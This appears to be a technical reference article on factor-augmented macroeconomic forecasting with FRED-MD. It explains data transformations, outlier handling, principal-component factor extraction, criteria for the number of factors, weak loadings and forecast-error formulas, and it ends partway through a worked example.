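# Factor-augmented forecasting from large datasets: linear principal components and nonlinear compression

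## Forecasting one economic series from hundreds of others

Factor-augmented forecasting is a statistical method for predicting one economic series, such as inflation or employment, from a large collection of other series. The forecaster first condenses the collection into a few numbers for each month or quarter, called factors, and then predicts the one series from those factors and its own past values. Economists at universities and central banks have worked with the method since the late 1990s. They usually condense the data with principal components, a linear method in which each factor is a weighted sum of the series. Some researchers have replaced this step with nonlinear ones, from squares of the series to neural networks, to see whether the forecasts improve.

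### The task and the data

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict US consumer price inflation or employment growth over the next twelve months. A standard public dataset for this is FRED-MD, a monthly table of US economic series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis maintains. When McCracken and Ng introduced it in *FRED-MD* (2015), the table had 134 series, including industrial production, payrolls, housing permits, interest rates, share prices and exchange rates. The number changes because statistical agencies discontinue series. The St. Louis Fed dropped one measure of the money stock in 2021, for example, and macroforecast's *FRED-MD* (2026), a documentation page for a forecasting package, lists 126 series in the spring 2026 file.

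The data form a panel, a table whose T rows are months and whose N columns are series. McCracken and Ng had 658 usable months, from 1960 to 2014, for about 130 predictors. A test of how well a method would have forecast in the past has to start much earlier in the sample, when fewer months were available. In January 1980, a forecaster with the same series would have had only about 240 months of data.

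Time-series models traditionally used only a handful of predictors, according to Stock and Watson's *Forecasting with Many Predictors* (2006). But single indicators are unreliable. Jonas Fisher, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, gave an example in the bank's *Forecasting inflation with a lot of data* (2000). Unemployment fell from high levels to low ones at least a year before the great inflations of the Vietnam War and the two oil shocks. It fell just as dramatically in the 1990s, but inflation barely rose. Fisher's explanation was that a single series may, by chance, move with the causes of inflation for a while and then stop doing so.

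### Why regression on every series fails

The opposite approach is to put all the series into one least-squares regression, with a coefficient for each. Fisher warned that this "can lead to disaster". Least squares picks the N coefficients that best fit the T past observations, and when there are many coefficients, they also fit much of the noise.

To see how much this costs, suppose the target really is a linear function of the series plus noise with variance σ². The squared forecast error then has an unavoidable part, σ², and an excess that comes from errors in the estimated coefficients. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) defines this excess as the expected squared distance between the forecast and the one that the true coefficients would give. For predictors that are uncorrelated and have unit variance, with N below T and σ² set to 1, *High-Dimensional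 Interpolators Can Be Fragile* (2026) gives it as

excess = (1/T) · trace(S⁻¹), where S = X'X/T

Here S is the sample covariance matrix of the predictors. The trace of its inverse is the sum of the reciprocals of its eigenvalues, and each eigenvalue measures how much some combination of the series varied in the sample. As N approaches T, some combinations hardly vary, so their eigenvalues are close to zero and the reciprocals are very large. The sample contains almost no information about these combinations, so least squares estimates their coefficients very imprecisely. Once N exceeds T, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the past data perfectly.

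If the predictors are normally distributed and independent from month to month, the average excess is σ²N/(T − N − 1), however strongly the predictors are correlated with one another. The table gives this excess, in multiples of σ², for regressions on 130 series and on four.

| Months of data (T) | 130 predictors | 4 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 14.4 | 0.03 |
| 240 | 1.19 | 0.02 |
| 658 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

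With 240 months, the regression on 130 series more than doubles the unavoidable error. Predicting the historical average would be more accurate unless the series explain more than about 54% of the target's variance. With four predictors, the threshold is below 2%. Real data make the problem worse than the formula implies, because economic series are persistent and the errors of twelve-month forecasts overlap, so 240 months carry less information than 240 independent observations would. Least squares also has a weakness when N is well below T. Knox, Stock and Watson point out in *Empirical Bayes Forecasts of One Time Series Using Many Predictors* that it is inadmissible with three or more predictors, meaning that some other estimator has an expected error that is never larger, whatever the true coefficients are, and is smaller for some of them.

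In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* (2025), Chi, Fan and colleagues forecast next month's change in the US unemployment rate from 130 predictors of the FRED-MD type, re-estimating their models every month. From 2000 onwards, their linear model with unrestricted coefficients had an average absolute error about 13% larger than that of a constant forecast. With moderate shrinkage, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, the linear model's error was about 7% smaller than the constant's. Each gap is only a little over one and a half standard errors, but both are in the direction we would expect from the arithmetic.

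Shrinkage is one remedy. The factor method is another, and it works by cutting the number of predictors before the regression starts.

### The two equations

The method assumes that a few common forces produce most of the co-movement in the panel. Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes*, published in 2002, wrote it as a pair of equations, which in the notation of this reference are

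X_t = ΛF_t + e_t

y_{t+h} = α + β'F_t + γ(L)y_t + ε_{t+h}

The upper equation describes the panel. X_t lists the values of the N series in month t, after the forecaster has converted them to growth rates or changes where necessary and put them on a common scale. F_t holds the values of the r factors in that month, where r is small, often between one and eight. Λ is a table of loadings with N rows and r columns, and each entry measures how strongly one series responds to one factor. The idiosyncratic component, e_t, is the part of each series that the factors do not explain. In FRED-MD, the strongest factor behaves like an index of real activity. McCracken and Ng found that it explains close to 70% of the variance of the main industrial production and employment series, compared with 16% for the average series in the panel.

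The lower equation forecasts the target, y, at a horizon of h months. In it, α is a constant and β holds one coefficient for each factor. The term γ(L)y_t is shorthand for a weighted sum of the target's own recent values, γ₀y_t + γ₁y_{t−1} and so on, where L shifts a series back one month. The error ε_{t+h} is the part of the outcome that the factors and the target's past cannot predict.

At horizons beyond one month, the equation usually forecasts growth over the whole span, with monthly growth on the right-hand side. For employment, y_{t+h} is (1200/h) times the logarithm of the ratio of employment in month t+h to employment in month t, which is the average growth rate in per cent per year. McCracken and Ng do the same for inflation but subtract the current month's inflation rate, so they forecast the change in inflation. Each horizon has its own equation.

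The factors F_t are unobserved, so forecasting takes two steps. In the compression step, the forecaster estimates the factors from the panel, normally as principal components, which are the linear combinations of the series that capture the most variance. The forecaster then fits the forecasting equation by least squares, using the estimated factors in place of the true ones, and inserts the latest values to get the forecast. A linear forecasting equation of this form is a diffusion-index model.

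Adding series to the big regression meant estimating more coefficients, but adding them to a compressed index makes the index more accurate. If every series equals a single factor plus independent noise of variance s², the average of N series equals the factor plus noise of variance s²/N. Stock and Watson proved in their companion paper, *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors*, that forecasts from estimated factors converge to forecasts from the true factors as N and T both grow. They concluded that the forecasts should be nearly optimal in large panels whatever the ratio of N to T. The theorem assumes that the series share a linear factor structure and that the target depends on them only through the factors. If the idiosyncratic component of one series also helps predict the target, compression discards that information.

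### Where the method came from

Economists used indexes to summarise the business cycle long before they had a statistical model of it. In the 1940s Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell, of the National Bureau of Economic Research, studied turning points with diffusion indexes. They scored each series 100 if it had risen over some span, 50 if it had not changed and 0 if it had fallen, and combined the scores of a group of series. In 1977 Thomas Sargent and Christopher Sims formalised the idea of a common cycle in a model where a few unobserved indexes drive many series over time. John Geweke published work on the same kind of model that year. For the next two decades researchers used these models mainly to study how series move together.

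In *Forecasting inflation* (1999), Stock and Watson started from the Phillips curve, the relation between inflation and unemployment. They predicted US inflation twelve months ahead and got better forecasts when they replaced unemployment with an index of aggregate activity built from 168 indicators. The Chicago Fed adopted the idea and began publishing a National Activity Index in 2001. The index is the first principal component of 85 monthly series on production, employment, consumption, housing, sales and inventories (Chicago Fed, 2026). Stock and Watson's 2002 article extended the approach to 215 series and eight targets, four of real activity and four of prices, and borrowed the name "diffusion index" from Burns and Mitchell.

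### How to read the accuracy figures

The 2002 article is also a good example of a pseudo-out-of-sample test, which replays history and lets each forecast use only earlier observations. Stock and Watson started with the data up to January 1970. They standardised the series, estimated the factors, chose the number of factors and lags, fitted the forecasting equation and made forecasts for 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. Then they moved forward one month and repeated these steps, until the sample ended in 1998. The test is called "pseudo" because it used figures as revised by 1999, which no forecaster had in 1970. A replay on old vintages, the datasets as they stood at the time, comes closer to real conditions. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page has vintages back to August 1999.

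The test yields a mean squared error for each method, the average of its squared forecast errors. Relative error is the method's mean squared error divided by that of a benchmark, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the benchmark. The benchmark is typically an autoregression, which predicts the target from its own past alone. For industrial production twelve months ahead, Stock and Watson reported a relative error of 0.57 for the factor forecast. Some authors report the square root of the ratio, here 0.75, which makes the same gain look smaller. The autoregression's typical error was 4.9 percentage points, and the factor forecast's was about 3.7.

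A relative error applies only to the target, horizon and period it was measured on. The same factor method had a relative error of 0.57 for industrial production, 0.72 for consumer prices and 0.91 for employment. McCracken and Ng found that adding the first FRED-MD factor to an autoregression improved twelve-month inflation forecasts over 1970 to 2014 as a whole, but gave no useful gain after 1990.

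### Two places where nonlinearity can enter

Burns and Mitchell's scoring was nonlinear, since a series that rose by a tenth of a per cent and one that rose by five per cent both counted as 100. Stock and Watson noticed that their own indexes, by contrast, are linear functions of the data. The first open question they listed in their conclusion was whether a nonlinear version of the factor model would forecast better.

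A forecaster can make either step of the method nonlinear:

- Nonlinear compression changes how the panel becomes factors. Example: compute principal components from the series together with their squares, [X, X²].
- A nonlinear forecasting equation keeps the linear factors and changes how they relate to the target. Example: add the square of the first factor to the equation.

Squaring a factor and squaring the series before averaging them recover different information. Suppose a panel has four standardised series whose only linear factor is their average. All four equal 0 in a calm month, while in a turbulent month two equal 2 and two equal −2. The factor and its square are 0 in both months, so no forecasting equation based only on this factor can tell the months apart, however flexible it is. The average of the squared series is 0 in the calm month and 4 in the turbulent one. If turbulence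 helps to predict employment, the forecaster has to change how the series are compressed to capture it.

In the opposite case, the factors can be linear but the forecasting equation needs to be nonlinear. For example, inflation might respond to economic activity only when activity is well above normal. A linear factor may still measure activity well, so the forecaster can add a nonlinear term in that factor to the forecasting equation and leave the factors unchanged.

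Some methods form the factors and forecast the target in one step. Chi and colleagues trained a neural network to predict unemployment directly from all 130 predictors, so its inner layers both formed the factors and related them to unemployment. This is a form of supervised compression, which uses the target when forming the factors. When such a network beats a diffusion-index model, one cannot tell from the comparison alone whether the gain came from nonlinear factors, a nonlinear forecasting equation or the use of the target. In this case, a version of the network restricted to linear functions produced nearly identical forecasts, so there was no gain from nonlinearity.

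## Preparing the data and extracting linear factors

The panel equation, X_t = ΛF_t + e_t, describes series that fluctuate around a fixed mean on a common scale. Few published economic series behave this way, so forecasters transform and standardise the series, fill gaps and decide how to treat extreme values before computing any factors. These choices affect nonlinear factors more than linear ones.

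### The series and their transformations

McCracken and Ng sorted the 134 series of the original FRED-MD into eight groups: output and income; the labour market; housing; consumption, orders and inventories; money and credit; interest and exchange rates; prices; and the stock market. The labour market group has 32 series, housing has 10, and the stock market has only four.

Most of the series have a trend, so they do not tend to return to their sample average. The theory of principal components assumes stationary series, whose mean, variance and autocorrelations do not change over time. McCracken and Ng gave each series a code for the transformation that should make it stationary. In the table, Δ is the month-to-month change.

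| Code | Transformation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | ten-year Treasury yield minus the federal funds rate |
| 2 | Δx | unemployment rate, federal funds rate |
| 4 | log x | housing starts and permits |
| 5 | Δ log x | industrial production, payroll employment |
| 6 | Δ(Δ log x) | money stock, hourly earnings |
| 7 | Δ(x_t/x_{t−1} − 1) | non-borrowed bank reserves |

Code 3 is the second difference, without logarithms. Non-borrowed reserves have their own code because they turned negative in 2008, and a negative number has no logarithm.

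Extracting principal components without first making the series stationary can produce factors that do not exist. Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022), in *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, simulated 100 unrelated series. Half were random walks, whose monthly changes are pure noise, and half were pure noise. In samples of 100 months, the first three principal components appeared to explain 38% of the variance. The usual criterion for the number of factors never gave the correct number, zero, and longer samples did not help.

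Some of the codes are debatable. FRED-MD takes the change in the unemployment rate, but other researchers use its level. Interest rates have trended down since 1980, and it is unclear whether that makes them nonstationary. McCracken and Ng (2020) found in *FRED-QD*, their quarterly version of the dataset, that the choice of codes can contribute substantially to forecast accuracy.

Changes to the list of series can affect the factors too. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Changes to FRED-MD*, the bank removed seven purchasing managers' series in June 2016 at the request of the institute that compiles them. Three of them had been among the ten series most closely tied to the first factor.

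### Standardising and filling gaps

To standardise a series, the forecaster subtracts its mean and divides by its standard deviation. Each series then has a variance of 1, so the panel has a total variance of N. Otherwise, the series with the largest numerical changes would dominate the factors. The unemployment rate usually changes by a tenth or two of a percentage point in a month, while the help-wanted index, a count of job vacancies in thousands, can change by hundreds.

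A forecaster who plans to square the series has to standardise them first. Suppose an index is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between the index and its square is 0.998, so the square adds almost no information. After standardising, the correlation is zero, and the square measures how far the index was from its mean that month, in either direction.

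FRED-MD also has gaps. The consumer sentiment survey was only quarterly until late 1977, and the trade-weighted dollar index starts in 1973. One solution is to drop the incomplete series. McCracken and Ng obtained a complete panel of 130 series from 1960 to 2014 by dropping four. Another is to fill the gaps with the factor model itself, using a procedure from Stock and Watson's 2002 article that statisticians call an EM algorithm:

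1. Set each missing value to zero, which is the mean of a standardised series.
2. Compute factors and loadings from the completed panel.
3. Replace each missing value with the value that the factors and loadings imply, converted back to the units of the series.
4. Recompute the means and standard deviations, standardise again and return to step 2, until the factors stop changing.

McCracken and Ng found that an index of real activity built from the filled panel was almost identical to one built from the complete panel. Filling is a bigger problem for squared data, because the value from step 3 has no idiosyncratic component and its square is therefore too small on average. If the factors explain half the variance of a standardised series, the squares of its filled-in values average about 0.5, compared with 1 for its observed values.

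### Extreme months

McCracken and Ng treat a value as an outlier if it lies more than ten interquartile ranges from the median of its series. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so for normally distributed data the limit is more than 13 standard deviations. They delete outliers and fill the gaps as they do other missing values. Hamilton and colleagues counted 79 such outliers, in 22 series, between 1960 and 2014. Though outliers are few, they can change the estimated number of factors. McCracken and Ng found eight after deleting them and nine when they kept them. In the simulations in *Principal Components and Regularized Estimation of Factor Models* (2017), the estimated number also rose with the share of variance that came from outliers.

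*Robust Factor Number Specification for Large-dimensional Elliptical Factor Model* (2018) keeps all extreme values in its analysis of FRED-MD rather than deleting them. It argues that economic data may have heavy tails, in which case replacing the extremes distorts the distribution.

Outliers became a serious problem in the pandemic. Ng (2021), in *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19*, calculated that without any adjustment the first factor would be 19 standard deviations from its mean in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 financial crisis. With the standard outlier rule, it would still be 13 standard deviations away. Hamilton and colleagues found that the rule marks 40 of the 126 series as outliers in April 2020 alone. Even after they deleted all 40, the first component fell so far that earlier recessions barely show on the same graph.

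A rough calculation shows why extreme months matter more after squaring. Suppose a series has 720 ordinary months, normally distributed with a variance of 1, and one extreme month.

| Size of the extreme month (standard deviations) | Its share of the variance of the series | Its share of the variance of the squared series |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 13% |
| 13 | 19% | 95% |
| 19 | 33% | 99% |

Principal components capture the directions of greatest variance in the data. With a 13-standard-deviation observation in April 2020, a component of the original series would still mostly reflect 60 years of business cycles, but a component of the squared series would be close to an indicator for that one month. Its coefficient in the forecasting equation would then depend on what the target did afterwards. Other nonlinear methods have a related difficulty. A method that compares months by their distance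 finds no month near April 2020, and a neural network trained on earlier data has to extrapolate far beyond its training sample.

Squaring also makes the transformation codes more important. Suppose wage growth jumps by d for one month and then returns to normal. Code 6 turns this into d followed by −d. These values sum to zero, but their squares sum to 2d². Squares of twice-differenced series therefore respond strongly to one-month blips, including measurement errors.

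*The Canonical Decomposition of Factor Models* (2023) deletes whole months of FRED-MD that look abnormal across the panel, including several in 2008 and in the pandemic. Ng instead regressed each series on measures of the pandemic, such as the growth of cases, hospital admissions or deaths, and computed factors from the residuals. Up to February 2020, her first factor was almost the same as the factor from older data, with correlations above 0.99. When she attributed all of April 2020's movement to economic causes, the first factor fell by up to 3.6 standard deviations that month. There was no such fall in her three other versions, which let the pandemic explain part of April's movement.

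Deleting crisis observations is a sensible default for linear factors. It has a drawback for nonlinear methods, because economic relationships are most likely to become nonlinear during crises. The linear and nonlinear methods need the same outlier treatment, or a comparison between them will partly measure the difference in treatment.

### One transformation for every series

Hamilton and colleagues have proposed a method that avoids both the codes and the outlier rules, most recently in an August 2026 revision of their paper. They object that the codes treat similar series very differently. A stationary series with a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99 looks much like a random walk, yet the usual procedure leaves the stationary series in levels and differences the random walk.

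Their method applies the same regression to every series. It predicts the value in month t from a constant and the twelve values from 24 to 35 months earlier. The residual is a two-year forecast error, and the principal components of these residuals serve as factors. Output and prices enter in logarithms, while interest rates and unemployment are left untransformed. Researchers do not have to decide which series are nonstationary, because least squares removes the trend. For a random walk, the coefficients on past values add up to approximately one, and the residual is approximately the change over 24 months.

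Two-year errors also have fewer outliers. The 24-month change in a random walk is the sum of 24 monthly shocks, so its standard deviation is √24, or 4.9, times that of one shock. A monthly shock of 19 standard deviations is therefore only 3.9 standard deviations of the two-year change. In April 2020 only two series exceeded the outlier limit, instead of 40. Hamilton and colleagues made no corrections for outliers. The downturns in their first component covered 98% of the months that the National Bureau of Economic Research dates as recessions, against 65% for the standard first component. They found that their components helped forecasting about as much as conventional ones.

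The method has drawbacks. A shock stays in the residuals for 24 months, and an extreme month can distort them again two years later. Hamilton and colleagues' first component jumps in April 2022 because the forecast for that month was based on data from the collapse of April 2020. Overlapping errors also create spurious factors in short samples. With 100 unrelated series, the usual criterion wrongly found factors in 97% of simulated samples of 400 months, 21% of samples of 600 and none of 800. For samples shorter than about 50 years, Hamilton and colleagues recommend one-year-ahead or one-month-ahead errors, but the outliers return with the one-month errors.

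### Principal components as a least-squares fit

Once the panel X is ready, with T rows and N columns, the factors F (T × r) and loadings Λ (N × r) are the ones that reproduce it most closely. They minimise the sum of squared differences between the data and the fitted values:

||X − FΛ'||² = Σ_i Σ_t (x_it − λ_i'F_t)²

Here λ_i holds the loadings of series i. Doubling all factors and halving all loadings leaves the fit unchanged, so their scale must be fixed. In *The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling*, Kutateladze (2021) uses the restrictions Λ'Λ/N = I and F'F diagonal, where I is the identity matrix. The solution then takes three steps.

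Suppose first that the loadings are given. Finding the factors for month t is then an ordinary regression of that month's N values on the loadings, with the solution

F_t = (Λ'Λ)⁻¹Λ'X_t = Λ'X_t/N

Each factor is therefore a weighted average of the series, with the loadings as weights. Next, put F = XΛ/N back into the sum of squares:

||X − FΛ'||² = trace(X'X) − (1/N) · trace(Λ'X'XΛ)

The term trace(X'X) is the total variation in the panel and does not depend on the loadings. Minimising the misfit is therefore the same as maximising the last term, the variation that the factors capture.

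With one factor, the loadings can be written as Λ = √N·v, where v has length 1, and the captured variation is v'X'Xv. Any such v is a combination c₁v₁ + … + c_N v_N of the orthonormal eigenvectors of X'X, with squared weights that sum to 1. If the eigenvalues are μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ …, the captured variation is c₁²μ₁ + … + c_N²μ_N. This weighted average is largest when all the weight is on μ₁, so the best loadings are √N times the first eigenvector. The same argument gives the next eigenvector for the next factor. With r factors, the misfit is the sum of the eigenvalues after the first r.

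The T × T matrix XX' gives the same factors up to scale. Multiplying X'Xv = μv by X gives XX'(Xv) = μ(Xv), so the component Xv is an eigenvector of XX' with the same eigenvalue. Bai and Ng (2021), in *Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings*, use this version. Their factors equal √T times the first r eigenvectors of XX', so they have unit variance (F'F/T = I), and the loadings are X'F/T. Both versions have the same fitted values.

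With 126 series and 800 months, X'X is smaller than XX', so the factors are quicker to compute from it. XX' is useful when there are more columns than months, as there may be after adding squares and products of the series, because it always has T rows and columns. Its entry for months s and t is the sum of x_is·x_it over all series, which measures how similar the two months were. Kernel principal components, a nonlinear method, replace this measure of similarity with another.

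### An example with three series

If three standardised series each have a correlation of 0.6 with the other two, their correlation matrix has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the vector (1, 1, 1) gives 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 in each position, so (1, 1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.2. Multiplying it by (1, −1, 0) gives (0.4, −0.4, 0), so this vector has eigenvalue 0.4, as does every other nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero. The eigenvalues 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 3, the total variance, so the first principal component, which weights the three series equally, explains 2.2/3, or 73%, of the variance.

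With loadings of 1 for each series, the factor is their simple average. If the series equal 2, 1 and 0 in some month, the factor is 1, so the fitted value of each series is 1 and the residuals are 1, 0 and −1. The second component is not unique because the two remaining eigenvalues are equal. Any contrast between the series, such as the first minus the second, captures as much variance as any other.

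The 73% figure overstates how much the series have in common. If a single true factor with unit variance creates the correlations, it explains 60% of each series' variance, and the other 40% is idiosyncratic. Averaging three series still leaves a third of the idiosyncratic variance, so the average has a correlation of 0.90 with the factor. With 100 such series, the first eigenvalue is 60.4, all the others are still 0.4, and the average has a correlation of 0.997 with the factor.

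### What the estimates converge to

Stock and Watson proved in 2002 that this holds far more generally. Under their assumptions, the first r principal components converge to the true factors, apart from their signs, as N and T grow. If the forecaster computes more than r components, the variance of the surplus ones shrinks to zero. The assumptions, which Hamilton and colleagues restate, are in plain words:

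- Every factor influences a substantial part of the panel. Adding more and more series that have nothing to do with a factor would violate this.
- Every factor keeps varying throughout the sample, and no two factors have the same variance.
- The idiosyncratic components are only weakly related to one another. Housing permits in two neighbouring regions may share some noise, but large parts of the panel may not.

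Stock and Watson also allowed the loadings to drift slightly over time.

In the same year, Jushan Bai and Serena Ng showed that the estimation error shrinks at least as fast as 1/min(√N, √T). A large N averages out the idiosyncratic noise in each month, and a large T gives more precise estimates of the loadings that serve as weights. For FRED-MD, √N is about 11 and √T about 28, so the number of series is the limiting factor. Bai and Ng later improved the rate to min(√N, T), which strengthens this conclusion. Doubling the sample from 800 to 1,600 months would leave the bound unchanged, while doubling the number of series would cut it by about 30% if the new series were equally informative.

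Bai and Ng's results concern the space that the factors span, not each factor individually. For any invertible r × r matrix H, FΛ' equals (FH)(H⁻¹Λ'), so we cannot tell from the data whether the factors are F or the combinations FH. With two factors, "activity" and "prices" fit the panel as well as their sum and difference. The restrictions on Λ and F select one version for convenience, a choice statisticians call a rotation.

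The rotation does not affect a linear forecast. If the estimated factors are H'F_t instead of F_t, least squares gives them the coefficients H⁻¹β instead of β, and the product is still β'F_t. The signs of the factors don't matter either, as long as the forecaster re-estimates the coefficients whenever the factors change. If a sign flipped between two months, using old coefficients with new factors would give a wrong forecast. McCracken and Ng guarded against this by requiring the first factor to be positive in January 1961, though in FRED-MD the sign never flipped.

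Some nonlinear equations lack this protection. Suppose the target depends on the square of (F₁ + F₂)/√2, which equals F₁²/2 + F₂²/2 + F₁F₂. An equation with F₁² and F₂² but without the product F₁F₂ cannot represent this target. The same equation can represent it if the factors are rotated so that (F₁ + F₂)/√2 is one of them. A forecaster who adds squared factors should therefore include their products too or accept that the result depends on the rotation.

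### How many factors to keep

Each additional component improves the fit to the panel, so a criterion for the number of factors has to charge for it. Bai and Ng's 2002 article proposed several. In the version that Hamilton and colleagues use, the forecaster chooses the k that minimises

IC(k) = log(1 − (ξ₁ + … + ξ_k)/N) + k · ((N + T)/(NT)) · log(min(N, T))

where ξ_j is the j-th largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. The first term is the logarithm of the share of variance that k factors leave unexplained. The second is a penalty that grows with each factor. Bai and Ng proved that, under assumptions like those above, the criterion picks the true number with a probability that approaches one as N and T grow.

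McCracken and Ng used a similar criterion, PCp2, which adds its penalty to the unexplained variance rather than to its logarithm, and selected eight factors. Together, the factors explain 47.6% of the variance of FRED-MD. The second explains 6.9% and mainly follows interest-rate spreads, and the third explains 6.6% and mainly follows prices. The shares then fall slowly from 5.1% for the fourth to 2.4% for the eighth. The first four factors were stable across older versions of the data, while the rest changed in importance and meaning.

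The logarithmic criterion favors eight factors over seven only narrowly. With 134 series and 658 months, the penalty is 0.044 per factor. Seven factors leave 54.8% of the variance unexplained and eight leave 52.4%, a reduction of 0.045 in the logarithm. McCracken and Ng found eight factors in three of the older versions of the dataset they examined and seven in the fourth.

The penalty also falls as the sample grows, from 0.076 per factor with ten years of data to 0.044 with 55 years. This explains some of the rise McCracken and Ng found when they re-estimated the number of factors each month, from two in early 1970 to seven or eight after 2000. Crises also raise the estimate. In the UK panel of 112 series in *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (2021), the estimate rose from four factors before the pandemic to between seven and nine after it began.

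Other criteria give very different answers. One alternative is to cut off the factors at the largest ratio between one eigenvalue and the next. In McCracken and Ng's figures, the first factor explains 2.3 times as much as the second, and no later ratio exceeds 1.3. *Weak Factor Analysis via Temporally Weighted PCA* (2025) uses a diagnostic of this kind and finds a single factor in FRED-MD data up to January 2025. The eigenvalues are consistent with both one factor and eight, because one dominant factor is followed by a gradual decline with no obvious place to stop. Neither criterion takes account of the forecast target, and a factor that explains 2% of the panel may still predict inflation.

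### Weak loadings and unrelated series

The gradual decline suggests that many factors in FRED-MD influence only part of the panel. Econometricians describe the strength of such a factor with an exponent α between 0 and 1, where the sum of its squared loadings grows in proportion to N^α as the number of series N increases. A strong factor, which affects a fixed share of all series, has α = 1. With 126 series, a factor with α = 0.5 affects roughly 11 of them.

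Bai and Ng's later paper shows that principal components still converge to weak factors, but more slowly. The average squared error is of order 1/N^α + (N^{1−α}/T)². With N = 126 and T = 800, the first term is about 11 times larger for α = 0.5 than for a strong factor. When factors differ in strength, the weakest one determines the rate. Onatski showed in 2012 that the estimates do not converge at α = 0, where adding series brings no further information about the factor. Bai and Ng established a normal distribution for the estimates only for α above one half. Choi and Yuan (2024), in *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors*, extended this to any α between 0 and 1, under suitable conditions on the noise.

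Boot and Keijsers (2025), in *Diffusion index forecasts under weaker loadings*, showed that when N and T grow together, the part of the forecast error that comes from estimation shrinks like 1/√N for strong factors, but only like the fourth root of 1/N for α = 0.5. Halving it would therefore take four times as many series and months in the strong case and 16 times as many in the weak one. They also compared principal components with ridge regression, which keeps all series in the regression and shrinks their coefficients. Principal components keep the first r eigenvalues whole and discard the others, while ridge regression scales all of them down gradually. Using too few components therefore drops a weak factor entirely, whereas ridge regression retains some of it. In their tests on FRED-MD, ridge regression was often more accurate when months outnumbered series.

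Adding unrelated series can also weaken a factor. If 20 series have pairwise correlations of 0.6, their first eigenvalue is 12.4, which is 62% of the variance. Adding 100 unrelated series cuts that share to about 10%. The component also gives the unrelated series small weights, because in 240 months two independent series typically have a correlation of about 0.06 by chance.

Adding series that are correlated only with one another can do more damage. Suppose 20 series share the factor of interest and have pairwise correlations of 0.3. The forecaster adds 20 regional versions of a single indicator, which have pairwise correlations of 0.5 and are uncorrelated with the original series. The first eigenvalue of the original block is 6.7 and that of the new block is 10.5, so the first component now tracks the regional indicator, and a forecaster who keeps only one factor loses the original one.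 Which factor comes first thus depends on which series the panel includes. In FRED-MD, the labour market and output groups make up more than a third of the series, which helps explain why its first factor measures real activity.

McCracken and Ng found 22 series in FRED-MD whose variance was about 90% idiosyncratic, including real estate loans, business loans and medical prices. They saw a case for dropping such series, and cited a 2006 article by Jean Boivin and Serena Ng on how noisy data can worsen factor estimates. But a series can also look unrelated to the rest because of a data error. The list included initial claims for unemployment insurance and the consumer price index for durables, which the St. Louis Fed later discovered it had been supplying without seasonal adjustment by mistake. It corrected the claims series in August 2015 and the price index in April 2017.

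## Turning linear factors into a forecast

After estimating the factors, the forecaster uses least squares to fit the equation that links them to the target, y_{t+h} = α + β'F_t + γ(L)y_t + ε_{t+h}. The regression can use only target values observed by the forecast date. When Stock and Watson made their first simulated forecast, in January 1970, the latest twelve-month growth rate they could use was the one that started in January 1969. Their regression therefore paired each month's factors from January 1960 to January 1969 with growth over the following twelve months, which gave 109 observations. They then put the January 1970 factors into the fitted equation to forecast growth over the next twelve months.

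The forecaster can compute the weights that turn series into factors from older data only. If she computes them from data up to January 1969 and applies them to January 1970, noise in the January 1970 data cannot have influenced the weights. Boot and Keijsers proved that this version converges faster when the idiosyncratic components are independent over time.

### Direct and iterated forecasts

A direct forecast uses a separate equation for each horizon. An iterated forecast uses a model of how the factors and the target move from one month to the next, applied twelve times to forecast a year ahead. Stock and Watson chose direct forecasts because iteration needs a time-series model of the factors, which has many coefficients. If each of eight factors depends on three lags of all eight, the model has 192 slopes to estimate.

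Small errors also compound under iteration. If a factor keeps 90% of its value from one month to the next, 31% of today's value remains after eleven months. Estimating the persistence at 85% would give 17% instead, roughly halving the factor's estimated effect on the target a year ahead. A direct regression estimates the twelve-month effect in one step. But consecutive twelve-month growth rates share eleven months, so 109 observations cover only about nine separate years. If the monthly model is right, iteration uses the data more efficiently.

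### Lags and the number of factors

Stock and Watson tried three versions of the equation. One had only current factors, between one and twelve of them. Another added up to six values of the target's own past. The last also allowed lagged factors, but no more than four factors in all. At every date they chose among the candidates with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is smallest for the preferred equation:

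BIC = log(SSR/n) + q · log(n)/n

Here SSR is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of observations and q the number of coefficients. With 109 observations, an extra coefficient has to reduce SSR by 4.2% to be worth including. With 444 observations, which Stock and Watson had by the end of 1997, a 1.4% reduction is enough. Most of their good forecasts used only one or two factors.

BIC assumes independent errors. Errors from overlapping twelve-month forecasts are strongly correlated, so an irrelevant variable can reduce SSR by more than the penalty allows for, and BIC tends to select too many variables. One can instead choose the settings that would have forecast best in the past. Wang, Zhu and Yu (2020), in *Variable Selection in Macroeconomic Forecasting with Many Predictors*, call this forward cross-validation and list it alongside BIC. Boot and Keijsers chose the number of factors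 in a similar way, up to a maximum of 50.

Lagged factors may be unnecessary because principal components can already contain them. If some series respond to an economic force immediately and others a month later, the panel has two factors, this month's force and last month's. To help the components pick up such delays, Stock and Watson also computed factors from a panel of 149 series and their first lags.

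### Forecast intervals

An interval around the forecast has to allow for three sources of error. Bai and Ng derived the formula in 2006. For large N and T, the variance of the forecast error is approximately

σ² + (1/T) · z_T'A z_T + (1/N) · β'Bβ

The first term is the variance of the shock ε, which nobody can forecast. The second comes from estimating the coefficients. In it, z_T contains the latest values of all regressors and A/T is the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients. The third comes from using estimated factors in place of true ones, and B/N is the covariance matrix of the errors in the latest factor estimates.

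Suppose one factor with unit variance explains 20% of the variance of each of 126 series, β² is 0.5, σ² is 1, and there are 240 months of data with independent errors. The second term is then (1 + F_T²)/240, and the third is 0.016.

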